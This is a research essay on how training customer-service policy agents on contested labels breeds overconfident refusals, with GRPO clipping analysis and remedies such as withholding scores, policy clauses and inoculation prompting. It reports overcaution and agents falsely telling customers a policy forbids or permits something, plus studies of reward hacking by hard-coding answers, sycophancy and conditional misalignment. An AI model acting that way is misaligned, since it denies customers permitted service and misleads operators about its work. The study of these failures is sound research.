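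A benchmark can score an agent's explanation separately from its actions. In one case from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent had to assess a request to backdate a subscription refund when no proof of cancellation was available. The agent made every required search and correctly paid nothing. But it reported that the refund was blocked, when the right answer was to defer the decision, so it scored zero, although it would have passed a check of the database alone.

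An agent can show certainty by refusing nearly every time or by wording each refusal firmly, and it can do one without the other. In DRIP-R, a second run of the same model often ended differently, yet a language-model judge gave GPT-5's messages an average of at least 4.83 out of 5 for support in the policy, whichever outcome the conversation reached. Such high scores are reasonable if the policy supports several outcomes, but the customer hears the case for only one and can't tell that there was a case for another.

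### How a single label produces certainty

Suppose ten careful readers consider the upgrade trick and six of them would refuse, but the training set contains only one label, "refuse". A model trained to imitate all ten opinions would learn to refuse 60% of the time. Training on the single label instead minimizes $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of refusing, and this is lowest at $p = 1$. Training therefore pushes even a model that already matches the readers toward always refusing. Reinforcement learning on that label has the same target, because the expected reward is $p$. In practice training stops before $p$ reaches 1, but the readers' disagreement can't slow the increase because it isn't in the training data.

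The database check ignores how refusals are worded, so training doesn't correct the wording either. If the model usually refuses with flat statements, rewarding refusals mostly reinforces flat statements. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that Search-R1, a search agent never rewarded in training for answering "unknown", abstained on fewer than 1% of unanswerable questions.

### When the rewards carry no information

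Clipping, a feature of GRPO, can make a model more decisive even when the rewards are random. Contradictory labels therefore may not leave an agent undecided, even if they are split evenly over the ten upgrade customers and the agent gets the same average reward whatever it does.

Developers often take several training steps on the same batch of attempts. To keep the model from changing too much, GRPO tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the model made the attempt:

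$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}, \qquad \text{objective} = \min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

Here $A$ is the advantage of the attempt, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. At that value, the objective stops raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt once the token has become 20% more likely, and stops lowering the probability of a token from a failed attempt once the token has become 20% less likely.

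Suppose a reply begins with a token that leads to refusal 90% of the time and one that leads to acceptance 10% of the time. The upper limit stops training from raising the acceptance token's probability further once it reaches 12%. For the refusal token, the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so it never restricts increases. The lower limit has the opposite effect, since it stops training from reducing the acceptance token's probability further once it reaches 8%. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

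In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin flips. They tracked its entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many replies and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They also calculate that clipping provides almost no learning signal of its own, so the model concentrates on fewer replies without learning which ones are better.

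Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the two limits in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. In both their proofs and experiments, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. With both set at 20%, the upper limit had the larger effect, and random rewards reduced entropy in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

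The result depends on several conditions:

- The rewards must be independent of the model's replies. Informative rewards change entropy in their own way.
- Some tokens must reach the limits. Chen and colleagues report that clipping usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training, and never more than 0.2% in their main model.
- The model must already have strong preferences. When Park and colleagues started from a model with random weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly, entropy stayed roughly constant. In a trained 3-billion-parameter model, by contrast, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions.
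- The upper limit must be tight enough. Some developers raise it, as in DAPO, to keep entropy from collapsing.

Random rewards can also make a model more decisive without clipping if it starts out fairly balanced. For a choice between two options, one of which has probability $\beta$, Chen and colleagues show that the expected change in entropy after a small training step has the opposite sign to

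$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is between 0.176 and 0.824, this is positive and entropy falls on average. Noise alone would tend to make a model that refuses 60% of the time more one-sided, toward either refusing or complying. If the model refuses 95% of the time, noise would tend to make it less certain unless clipping prevented it.

Applying these results to policy agents is an inference, because the experiments used math problems and drew a random reward for every attempt. An airline case keeps the same label throughout training, so a model that can tell the ten customers apart gets a consistent signal from each. Even if contradictory labels give no information about whether to refuse, the reward still penalizes a wrong payment or an extra bag. Entropy could also fall because the agent's wording has become fixed, even if its decision still varies. Clipping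 doesn't specifically favor refusal, so a model that usually grants the upgrade trick could become more certain about granting it.

### Why the agent leans toward refusal

One possible reason is that labelers are cautious. A mistaken refund appears in the accounts, while a customer wrongly denied one may just leave. This is plausible, but the τ-bench labels don't clearly show it. Four of the seven original gold actions on Cao's list gave customers what they wanted or a certificate. Sierra's revision was more cautious, since it withdrew two certificates.

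The scoring also rewards inaction. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, higher than GPT-4o's 35%, and 6% on its retail tasks. A weak agent can refuse correctly on its first attempt, whereas a correct booking takes many steps, so refusals may earn much of the reward early in training. GRPO compares attempts within each case, and refusing earns nothing where the gold action is a booking, so the agent doesn't necessarily learn to refuse everything. But when it can't work out a case, refusing is a guess that takes few steps.

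Most agents also start from models with safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studies how such models respond when someone wants to get around a rule that doesn't deserve compliance. Its 1,290 synthetic cases include rules from illegitimate authorities, unjust or absurd rules, sound rules applied unfairly, and rules with a justified exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status. A control group contains fair rules that a model should not help anyone evade.

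Across 18 model configurations, the models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases with defective rules, counting sympathetic replies that still left the user unable to do what they had asked about. They declined in 59.6% of the cases where helping required no independently dangerous knowledge. They declined 95.8% of the control requests, so they did distinguish between good and bad rules to some extent.

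According to a language-model judge, in 56.5% of refusals the model had considered whether the defect undermined the rule. Human reviewers found that the judge overcounted these cases, so the true share is probably lower. Still, many models considered the reason for an exception and refused anyway. Rates of helping varied widely, with 7.7% for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning and 58.0% for Grok-4. But Grok-4 also helped with 33.5% of the control requests, so much of its helpfulness was general permissiveness.

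This is indirect evidence about airline agents. The models had no operator's policy in their prompts, and the rules belonged to third parties such as landlords and employers, whereas an airline's agent is supposed to enforce the airline's own rules. Pattison and colleagues also removed every case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, so the study didn't measure contested cases. But the upgrade trick is also a request to get around a restriction, and a model that already tends to decline such requests will produce more refusals for a "refuse" label to reinforce.

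### Harmless requests that resemble refused ones

Refusals can also spread to requests with similar wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, started with harmful training requests, such as one asking how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent and keep the rest, which left a request about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely. They then made three more versions of each harmless request, each less similar to the original. In the filing cabinet example, the last version asks how to obtain documents safely from an office.

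They trained a version of Llama 3 that had rarely refused anything, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum \ell(\text{harmful request, refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum \ell(\text{harmless request, answer}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the model learns only from refusals. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it also learns from ordinary harmless requests.

| Harmless test request | Refused before training | After refusals only | With ordinary harmless data |
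|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Free to drop several details | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

After training on refusals alone, the model refused almost everything in the test, including the versions furthest from the originals. Adding ordinary harmless data reduced these refusals, but mostly for requests that were less similar to the ones it was trained to refuse.

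Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples with just 248 harmless ones derived from the harmful requests. Refusals of everyday requests fell from 57.2% to 21.1%, and refusals of database-coding questions fell from 99.1% to 5.4%. The improvement depended on how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful requests. When they were loose rewrites, the model refused 60.3% of everyday requests. Even with the close rewrites, the model refused more everyday requests than the 5% it had refused before training. On one set of harmful requests, the change also raised the share that got past the model's refusals from 1.4% to 8.0%.

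The refusals spread less widely with reinforcement learning. Even with the ordinary data, a model trained this way refused only 6.7% of everyday requests and no grade-school math problems, but it refused 98.5% of a set of harmless requests designed to look harmful. This suggests that an agent trained this way might answer most customers normally but still refuse those whose requests resemble a refused one.

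Xue and colleagues counted refusals crudely, by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when measured by a similar search and 20.9% when measured by judges. An error of that size could change some of the comparisons, but it can't explain a rise from 4% to 100%.

The refusals in this study were correct, unlike gray-zone labels, yet the model still learned to refuse requests it should have answered. For an airline, the matching harmless examples would be requests for upgrades that the policy expressly permits, worded almost the same as the upgrade trick. These examples would keep the model from refusing permitted upgrades but wouldn't settle whether it should refuse the trick.

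The standard phrases in refusals also contribute. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split training refusals into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of the danger. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 such refusals and 1,024 ordinary examples, then tested it on harmless questions that sound risky, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one set of these questions, the model complied 39% of the time after training on both parts and 71% after training on the explanation alone. Compliance was highest, at 80%, when the explanations named the specific danger. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low, between 2% and 6%.

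The stock statement also made the model's first token more predictable. Part of the problem was this repetition rather than the language of refusal. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", compliance on the same questions fell to 44%. Company transcripts may have the same weakness if every refusal opens with "Unfortunately, our policy doesn't allow". An agent could learn to produce this opening when a familiar word appears, and then complete the sentence as a refusal.

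To test whether single words can act as cues, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to responses about requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. When it was "money", compliance with money questions fell from 60% to 36%. But it also fell to 42% when a different word was chosen, so most of the drop came from having refusal statements anywhere in the training data.

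Examples of refusals in a prompt can make a model wrongly refuse ordinary tasks, even without training. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed 20 such examples before ordinary agent tasks. Wrongful refusals rose from 0% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B but only to 0.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the size of the effect evidently depends a great deal on the model.

### False refusals in current agents

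General chat models now rarely refuse the harmless questions in older tests. The models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* refused at most 2.8% of the questions in XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. On another hard set, a separate filter that blocks requests before or during the reply caused about 74% of Claude Opus 5's refusals, so retraining the model wouldn't remove those refusals.

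Figures for customer-service agents are scarcer. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) gave eight shopping agents ten lawful but politically sensitive requests each. Four agents refused none outright, one refused one, and three refused two each. These rates are very rough because each agent got only ten requests, and they measure political caution more than how agents read a store's policy.

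The best evidence against a general bias toward refusal comes from *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote policies for 30 fictional companies and tested nine recent models as chatbots on 900 requests that involved more than one rule. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask about lunch options when the chatbot is allowed to describe products but not to give personal medical advice. The right reply gives the product information and leaves out the advice.

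The models got 33.1% of these requests wrong. When Liu and colleagues tested five of the models on one rule at a time, each failed only 2% to 4% of the time. The highest error rate, 55.2%, was on requests designed to get the chatbot to give information before a required check. Requests designed to make it mix protected and permitted information came next, at 48.5%. This pattern suggests that current models often disclose too much, although a chatbot can also fail such requests in other ways, including by refusing too much.

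None of these tests measures firm refusals in gray-zone cases. Each test request had a correct response, but refusing is defensible in a gray-zone case, so a rate of wrongful refusals can't be defined there. A better measure would be how often an agent tells customers that the policy forbids something when the policy leaves it open. No published benchmark appears to report this.

### Unwarranted permission and the case for caution

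The same mechanisms can produce overconfident permission. If the labeler had entered "allow" for all ten upgrade customers, training on that single label would push the agent toward granting every such request, and perhaps toward telling customers that the policy permits it. In PolicyBank, a lesson drawn from one insured customer led the agent to let an ineligible customer cancel.

In *The Agent Knew* (2026), an agent on a τ²-bench airline task cancelled a reservation and told the customer that it qualified for a full refund "because the booking was made within the last 24 hours". The customer had booked earlier than that, and no other ground for cancelling applied. The policy settled this case, so gray-zone labels aren't needed to explain the error. But it shows that agents also misstate policies in the customer's favor, which costs the operator money immediately.

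An operator may therefore reasonably prefer an agent that refuses when in doubt. The customer can usually ask again or reach a supervisor, while a refund is hard to recover. A workaround that succeeds once may also spread among customers. Let $q$ be the probability that the operator would want the request granted, $C_G$ the cost of granting it wrongly and $C_R$ the cost of refusing it wrongly. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

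$$q < \frac{C_G}{C_G + C_R}.$$

If a wrongly granted flight change costs the airline $200 and a wrongful refusal costs it $50 in goodwill, the agent should refuse unless it is at least 80% sure that the airline would approve the change.

Operators can also write this preference down. The compensation section in the τ²-bench version of the airline policy, used by Barres and colleagues, ends with "Do not offer compensation for any other reason than the ones listed above." The policy therefore settles the case of a customer who wants a certificate because a steward was rude, and a firm refusal that cites it is correct. The sentence also weakens the lenient reading of task 2, since it rules out compensation for reasons the policy doesn't list. The passages on upgrades and flight changes have no equivalent sentence that covers the upgrade trick.

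A preference for caution can justify refusing, even every time, but it doesn't justify a false explanation. A cautious agent can tell the customer that the rules don't clearly allow the change and that it won't make the change without clear permission, so the customer knows there is something to dispute.

The right amount of caution also differs between operators. If a hotel guest asks for a second pillow, wrongly granting the request might cost $2 and wrongly refusing it $50. The hotel's agent should then grant the request unless the chance that the hotel would approve is below 4%.

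## Leaving contested cases out, or deciding them in the policy text

An airline and a hotel may want opposite answers in a gray-zone case that their policies don't cover, so no single label suits every operator. A developer who trains one agent for both can avoid choosing a label by giving no training signal on the contested decision. Or the developer can settle the case by adding a sentence to the policy, so that the label follows from text the agent can read.

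### What to leave unscored

The simplest form of withholding is to drop the whole case. In the 100-case example, the developer would delete the ten cases in which customers propose to upgrade and then change flights. This also removes everything else the agent could learn from those conversations, such as finding the right reservation, working out the fare difference and waiting for the customer to say yes before charging a card.

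Scoring only what the policy determines keeps those lessons. In imitation, the developer can give each token a weight $m_t$ and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

with $m_t = 0$ on the tokens that carry the decision and $m_t = 1$ elsewhere. The justification needs a weight of zero too, because learning to write "since basic economy tickets can't be changed" would teach the refusal by another route.

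In reinforcement learning, the developer can accept any defensible outcome and check the rest:

$$r = r_{\text{state}} \times r_{\text{facts}} \times r_{\text{claims}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{state}}$ is 1 if the final database matches any defensible one, $r_{\text{facts}}$ is 1 if the agent checked the facts it needed, and $r_{\text{claims}}$ is 1 if it told the customer nothing false about the policy. An agent that refuses the upgrade trick gets full reward if it admits that the rules don't cover the request, but nothing if it says "our policy doesn't allow that." *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) similarly uses separate measures on τ-bench for what the agent did and what it said about the policy, but it uses them for evaluation, and a language model makes both judgments.

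Listing every defensible database state is hard. On task 32, each of the three models in Cao's audit once combined the upgrade and the new flight in a single call. Cao considers the result equivalent to the gold one, but all three attempts scored zero.

The check on claims can also affect the decision that the developer meant to leave alone. Suppose the agent refuses in half of its attempts, and 80% of its refusals cite a ban that doesn't exist, while 20% of its approvals cite a permission that doesn't exist. Approvals then earn the reward four times as often, and GRPO pushes the agent toward approving. A developer could prevent this by comparing each attempt only with attempts that made the same decision $d$:

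$$A_i = R_i - \text{average of } R_j \text{ over attempts with } d_j = d_i.$$

The advantages then sum to zero among the refusals and among the approvals, so the reward can improve the explanations with little net effect on the decision. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody appears to have tried it on policy agents.

### Finding the contested cases

Withholding requires the developer to know which cases are contested. One method is to have several people label each case independently, with only the policy to go on. If a share $q$ of competent readers would refuse, then $n$ labelers all agree with probability

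$$q^n + (1-q)^n.$$

For $q = 0.6$, two labelers agree 52% of the time and five all agree 9% of the time, so two labels per case would miss about half of such cases. Asking each labeler for every action they could defend, as Borkakoty and colleagues did with return requests, requires fewer labelers because a single careful person can flag the case.

Reviewing the policy clause by clause finds gaps before anyone writes a case. Cao identified all 17 ambiguities from the policy text before looking at any transcript. Twelve had no confirmed effect on the existing tasks but could produce gray-zone cases when someone writes new tasks. The method's weakness is that reviewers disagree about which interpretations a competent reader could defend.

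Disagreement among models is the easiest sign of a gray-zone case to collect, but models also disagree about cases that are merely hard, and they may agree on a gray-zone case because they share a habit. Some developers use disagreement to select training examples rather than to exclude them. For training on images and text, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps only the examples on which four models fail to reach a consensus, on the grounds that complex, ambiguous and edge cases are the most informative. That can make sense for hard questions with a good answer, but in a set of policy cases it would increase the proportion of gray-zone cases. If models disagree on 80% of gray-zone cases and 20% of determined ones, filtering the 100 airline cases this way would raise the gray-zone share from 10% to 31%.

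A low success rate is an even worse signal, because it may mean that the case is contested, that the label is wrong, or that the models aren't good enough yet. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers to this kind of benchmark, reports that a human agent completed selected tasks that the models had failed in every trial. It also reports that a manual review of all 580 test tasks found 101 that needed correction.

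Filtering by success can even create a consistent bias. Suppose a developer drops every airline task with at most one success in Cao's 12 attempts. Tasks 2, 27 and 32 are removed, while 5, 13, 29 and 45 stay. Tasks 32 and 45 raise the same question about upgrades but have opposite labels. The filter removes task 32, where the upgrade trick is allowed, and keeps task 45, where it is refused, so only the refusal label remains. Some attempts at task 32 failed on technicalities, but in general a success filter tends to keep the gray-zone labels that agree with what the models already do.

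### The reduced airline benchmark

The best-known example of leaving cases out comes from evaluation. Princeton's reduced version of the τ-bench airline set keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. The 13 agents on its leaderboard solve 62% of those tasks on average, while the 13 agents on Princeton's leaderboard for the full set solve 44% of all 50. If the agents are the same, they solved about a quarter of the tasks that Princeton removed. In a similar comparison, Kirgis and colleagues found that excluding tasks with errors and ambiguities raised the average share of tasks an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

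Princeton excluded many tasks for reasons unrelated to gray zones, such as answer keys with the wrong passenger details, gold actions that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling, and requests that are impossible because the dates have passed. Ambiguous task descriptions were another reason, but Princeton doesn't say how many tasks it excluded for each reason. The higher scores therefore don't measure how much damage contested cases do.

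*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's database comparison as providing "unambiguous success criteria". The comparison is unambiguous, but these exclusions show that the target database can still be a bad choice.

Dropping a contested case from a test is also simpler than dropping one from training, because it gives a cleaner measurement of the remaining tasks without changing the agent. Removing a case from the training set changes what the agent learns, and the agent will still encounter cases of that kind.

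### When raters disagree about preferences

Most of the evidence on dropping contested training examples comes from preference data, in which raters choose the better of two responses. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs whose label conflicted with the scores a separately trained reward model gave the two responses. Llama and Qwen models trained with DPO on the remaining pairs did better on almost all benchmarks.

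Many of the removed labels may have been wrong rather than contested. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models together to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. Humans agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of the reversals. When one older reward model was used instead, the figures were 69% and 57%. If people agree that a label should be reversed, the case wasn't contested. These results are therefore good evidence for removing errors, but weaker evidence about cases in which either answer is defensible.

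Filtering also has drawbacks. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that when labels come from ordinary users, a lenient threshold lets careless labels through, while a strict one may leave too little data for DPO. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a more useful distinction. It drops labels that contradict themselves, but when raters differ about how good a response is, it keeps their ratings and trains the reward model to predict a distribution over quality levels. An agent developer could likewise drop the task with the wrong passengers and record how labelers disagreed about the upgrade trick.

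Developers often discard ties instead. In the data used for *ResponseRank* (2025), 26.32% of the annotations were ties, and both training and evaluation ignored them. An earlier alternative, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), gives ties a probability of their own. If $d$ is the difference in implicit reward between two responses and $\alpha > 0$ sets how common ties are, one version uses

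$$p(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad p(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-\alpha) - \sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

A tie is most likely when the difference $d$ is 0, so training on a tie pushes $d$ toward zero. Dropping the pair means that only the other examples affect $d$.

A recorded tie doesn't make the model choose evenly, however. DPO measures implicit reward relative to the model's starting point $\pi_0$:

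$$d = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right].$$

This is zero when training has not changed the odds between the two responses. If the agent initially preferred a refusal to an approval by nine to one, labeling the two a tie pulls it back toward those odds. The tie protects the agent's original preference from the influence of other labels, but does not correct it.

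### Why withholding isn't neutral

Customers will still propose the upgrade trick after the developer drops it from training. The agent will then rely on the habits it started with and what it learned from similar cases. In the 100-case example, the most similar remaining cases are the 15 in which a basic economy customer asks for a flight change and the agent should refuse. Xue and colleagues found that refusals spread most readily to requests that resemble the refused ones, so an agent may learn to refuse the upgrade trick without any labeled example of it. Adding permitted upgrades with similar wording would offset some of those refusals, but it still wouldn't settle how to handle the trick.

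Dropping many cases also loses useful behavior. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, built training sets in which most answers had both a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as historical background combined with dangerous advice about extreme sports. Only 5% of the answers had the wanted trait alone. Models trained on that 5% kept much less of the wanted trait than models trained on a full set of clean answers. Repeating the small set to match the normal amount of training helped, but response quality fell, and in some setups many responses were unusable. An airline that drops ten cases in 100 would lose far less than this. A shop whose return policy leaves most difficult returns open would lose more than the airline.

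Training only on settled cases may also teach the agent that every case has an answer. All 90 determined cases end in a firm decision that the policy text supports, so none of them shows the agent what to do, or what to tell the customer, when the text doesn't settle the case. This risk is plausible because Search-R1 almost never abstained after training that never rewarded abstention, but no published experiment appears to test whether leaving out contested cases has this effect on policy agents. Keeping the dialogue and rewarding truthful statements about the policy should reduce the risk, because the agent would practice admitting gaps in the policy.

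Leaving contested cases out of training is still better than labeling them arbitrarily when the developer has no idea what operators want. It doesn't deliberately train the agent toward either answer, and the developer can measure how the starting model tends to decide these cases before training and check whether that changes. But a developer who leaves them out accepts the model's existing tendency as the agent's rule for these cases, whether or not any operator would want it.

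### Writing the answer into the policy

The second remedy is to decide the contested case in the policy text. Cao proposes adding a sentence to the airline policy that would bar agents from suggesting an upgrade as a way around a restriction, unless the customer asks for one. According to Cao, this would fix every task about the upgrade trick at once, whereas Sierra revised tasks one by one.

In the original task 32, Ivan Rossi is willing to upgrade but never asks to, so the new sentence would make the gold action wrong. In Sierra's revised task he does ask, but the sentence only lifts the ban on proposing an upgrade. It doesn't establish that an upgraded ticket can be changed, so Kimi's reading that the restriction still applies after the upgrade would remain defensible.

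A clause that answers the disputed question directly works better. An airline could choose either of these:

- **Permissive clause:** "After a customer pays to upgrade from basic economy, the agent may change the flights under the rules for the new cabin."
- **Restrictive clause:** "A customer who booked basic economy cannot change flights, even after upgrading."

The developer can train on both the permissive and the restrictive clause by pairing the same request with each and setting the gold action to match. Suppose a customer who bought a basic economy ticket to Seattle three days ago wants to leave on May 21 instead of May 20, and offers to upgrade first. Under the permissive clause, the gold database has an economy reservation for May 21 and a charge for the differences in price. Under the restrictive clause, the database stays as it was, and the agent explains that upgrading wouldn't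 allow the change. Two similar requests complete the set of examples.

| Request | Permissive clause | Restrictive clause |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade and keep the same flights | Upgrade | Upgrade |
| Fly a day later without upgrading | Refuse | Refuse |
| Upgrade only in order to fly a day later | Upgrade, then change the flight | Refuse |

The first two rows prevent the agent from learning that a restrictive clause means refusing everyone. In the third row, an agent that ignores the clause and refuses with probability $q$ has an average reward of

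$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever its leaning. It can do better only by using the clause.

With GRPO, the agent's existing habit can slow this down. GRPO compares attempts only within one prompt, and the two clauses make two different prompts. If the agent refuses 95% of the time under either clause, only 19% of groups of four contain at least one approval. The other groups contain only refusals, so they provide no training signal. Using groups of 16 raises the share with an approval to 56%. Alternatively, the developer can first train the agent to imitate a few correct transcripts.

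If every restrictive clause contains "even after", the agent may learn the phrase instead of the meaning, so the developer should vary the wording and position of each clause. Permissive and restrictive clauses should also be equally common, because Liu, Baldini and colleagues found that a guardrail flagged everything after training on policy edits that only forbade things. Their results on edited policies are the closest evidence that this kind of training helps. No published experiment appears to have trained customer-service agents on opposite clauses for gray-zone requests.

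### Default clauses for everything else

An operator cannot write a separate clause for every gap, but can write one that applies whenever the other rules do not cover a case. The airline might use "If these rules do not clearly allow an action, do not take it, and tell the customer that the rules do not cover the request." A hotel might prefer "If these rules do not cover a request, grant it if it costs less than $20." Refusing a second pillow would then clearly violate the hotel's policy.

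A developer can train an agent under opposite defaults, just as under opposite clauses. Varying the default addresses the silence rule, which editing individual clauses can't do. An agent that refuses whenever the policy is silent takes the gold action under the airline's default but not under the hotel's.

A default clause works best for scope gaps and missing edges. It helps less when two rules conflict or a term lacks a definition, because the agent must first decide whether the policy covers the case. With the upgrade trick, one reader may think that no rule covers the sequence, while another thinks that "without changing the flights" already forbids it. The airline's default handles this well, since an action that is arguably forbidden isn't clearly allowed. The hotel's wording would not settle the disagreement.

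OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for general chat models. The Model Spec, the company's public document on intended model behavior, contains defaults that apply unless users or developers override them. For gray areas, it also lists considerations to weigh, called rubrics, such as preferring reversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the goal. Rubrics cover more situations than a fixed default, but they still leave some gray-zone cases unsettled because two competent readers can weigh the same considerations differently.

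### Explaining a label with a training instruction

A developer who already has a large set of suspect labels and can't rewrite each policy can use inoculation prompting to train on them while limiting what the model learns. The developer trains with an added prompt instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, then removes the instruction before deployment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

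Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. When the training data included no instruction, the model later answered about 60% of ordinary prompts in Spanish. When the Spanish half carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French. They suggest that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general. This fits the earlier imitation formula, where a label's push is $1-p$. If an agent refuses the upgrade trick half the time, a "refuse" label has a push of 0.5, but if an instruction to refuse all workarounds has raised that rate to 95%, the push is only 0.05.

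Wichers and colleagues ran the test that most resembles training on arbitrary labels. They trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Stating the pattern in the training prompt recovered most of the accuracy the model would otherwise have lost. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

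A policy clause that settles a gray-zone case can have the same effect as an inoculation instruction. "A customer who booked basic economy cannot change flights, even after upgrading" explains the refusal, so the agent should be less likely to learn to refuse workarounds in general. Unlike an inoculation instruction, which is removed after training, the clause is also meant to teach the agent to follow such clauses wherever they appear.

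Inoculation prompting can have a large effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three models. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), a Qwen model trained on programs that hard-code the expected answers went on to hard-code them in 96.3% of new problems. A refined form of inoculation cut this to 4.9%, and the model wrote correct code for 65.4% of the problems. The effect was smaller for sycophancy, where the rate at which the model endorsed a user's wrong answer fell only from 29.8% to 17.7%. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* adds that the method rarely gets models to supply the right answer. Removing a habit of refusal likewise wouldn't teach an agent what the airline wants.

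Results for reinforcement learning are mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. Africa and Holmes cite other work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

The unwanted behavior can also come back. When Africa and Holmes gave the inoculated Qwen model the training instruction or a close variant, it hard-coded answers 75.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the original model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that even an opposite instruction can bring the behavior back. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the trained models rarely or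 never gave their name as Hitler, but they often did after "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The rates varied greatly between training runs. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers removed the effect of opposite instructions, but the exact training instruction still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time.

This is a serious concern for policy clauses, because permissive and restrictive clauses look alike. An agent that has seen only the restrictive clause might refuse when another airline's policy permits the upgrade trick in similar words. Training under both clauses addresses this. Dymkiewicz and colleagues provide some support for this with the refined method that Africa and Holmes used, which attaches the inoculation instruction to all doubtful examples and shows the clean 5% repeatedly under varied ordinary prompts, including some that negate the instruction.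 The unwanted trait then appeared less often under every kind of prompt that didn't ask for it.

In their experiments, treating an example with the unwanted trait as clean made the trait spread much more, while needlessly inoculating a clean example did little harm. A developer who is unsure whether an airline case is contested should therefore probably treat it as contested.

Another drawback of inoculation is that behavior learned under any fixed training prompt can come to depend on that prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that removing even irrelevant sentences from the prompt sometimes suppressed what a model had learned with them, and that inoculation often suppressed wanted traits too. Rephrasing the instruction many times restored the wanted traits, but usually some of the unwanted ones as well. Wichers and colleagues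 also note that the developer must know the unwanted behavior in advance. Ten refusals could teach the workaround rule, the silence rule or the basic-economy rule, so it isn't obvious which one the instruction should describe. Writing a policy clause that decides the request avoids this guess.

### Who decides, and what the text still leaves open

A developer can write opposite clauses for training without anyone's approval, because the simulated airline has no managers and the developer wants the agent to follow whichever rule it reads. A real airline has to pick one rule, and that choice must be made by someone with the authority to accept the lost revenue or the complaints, not by a labeler or the agent's developer.

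This takes time and has to be repeated. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Some changes are prompted by finding that reasonable interpretations of the text lead to different behavior. OpenAI compares the document to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings as well. A small airline won't have dozens of people to work on its policy, but its policy is also much shorter.

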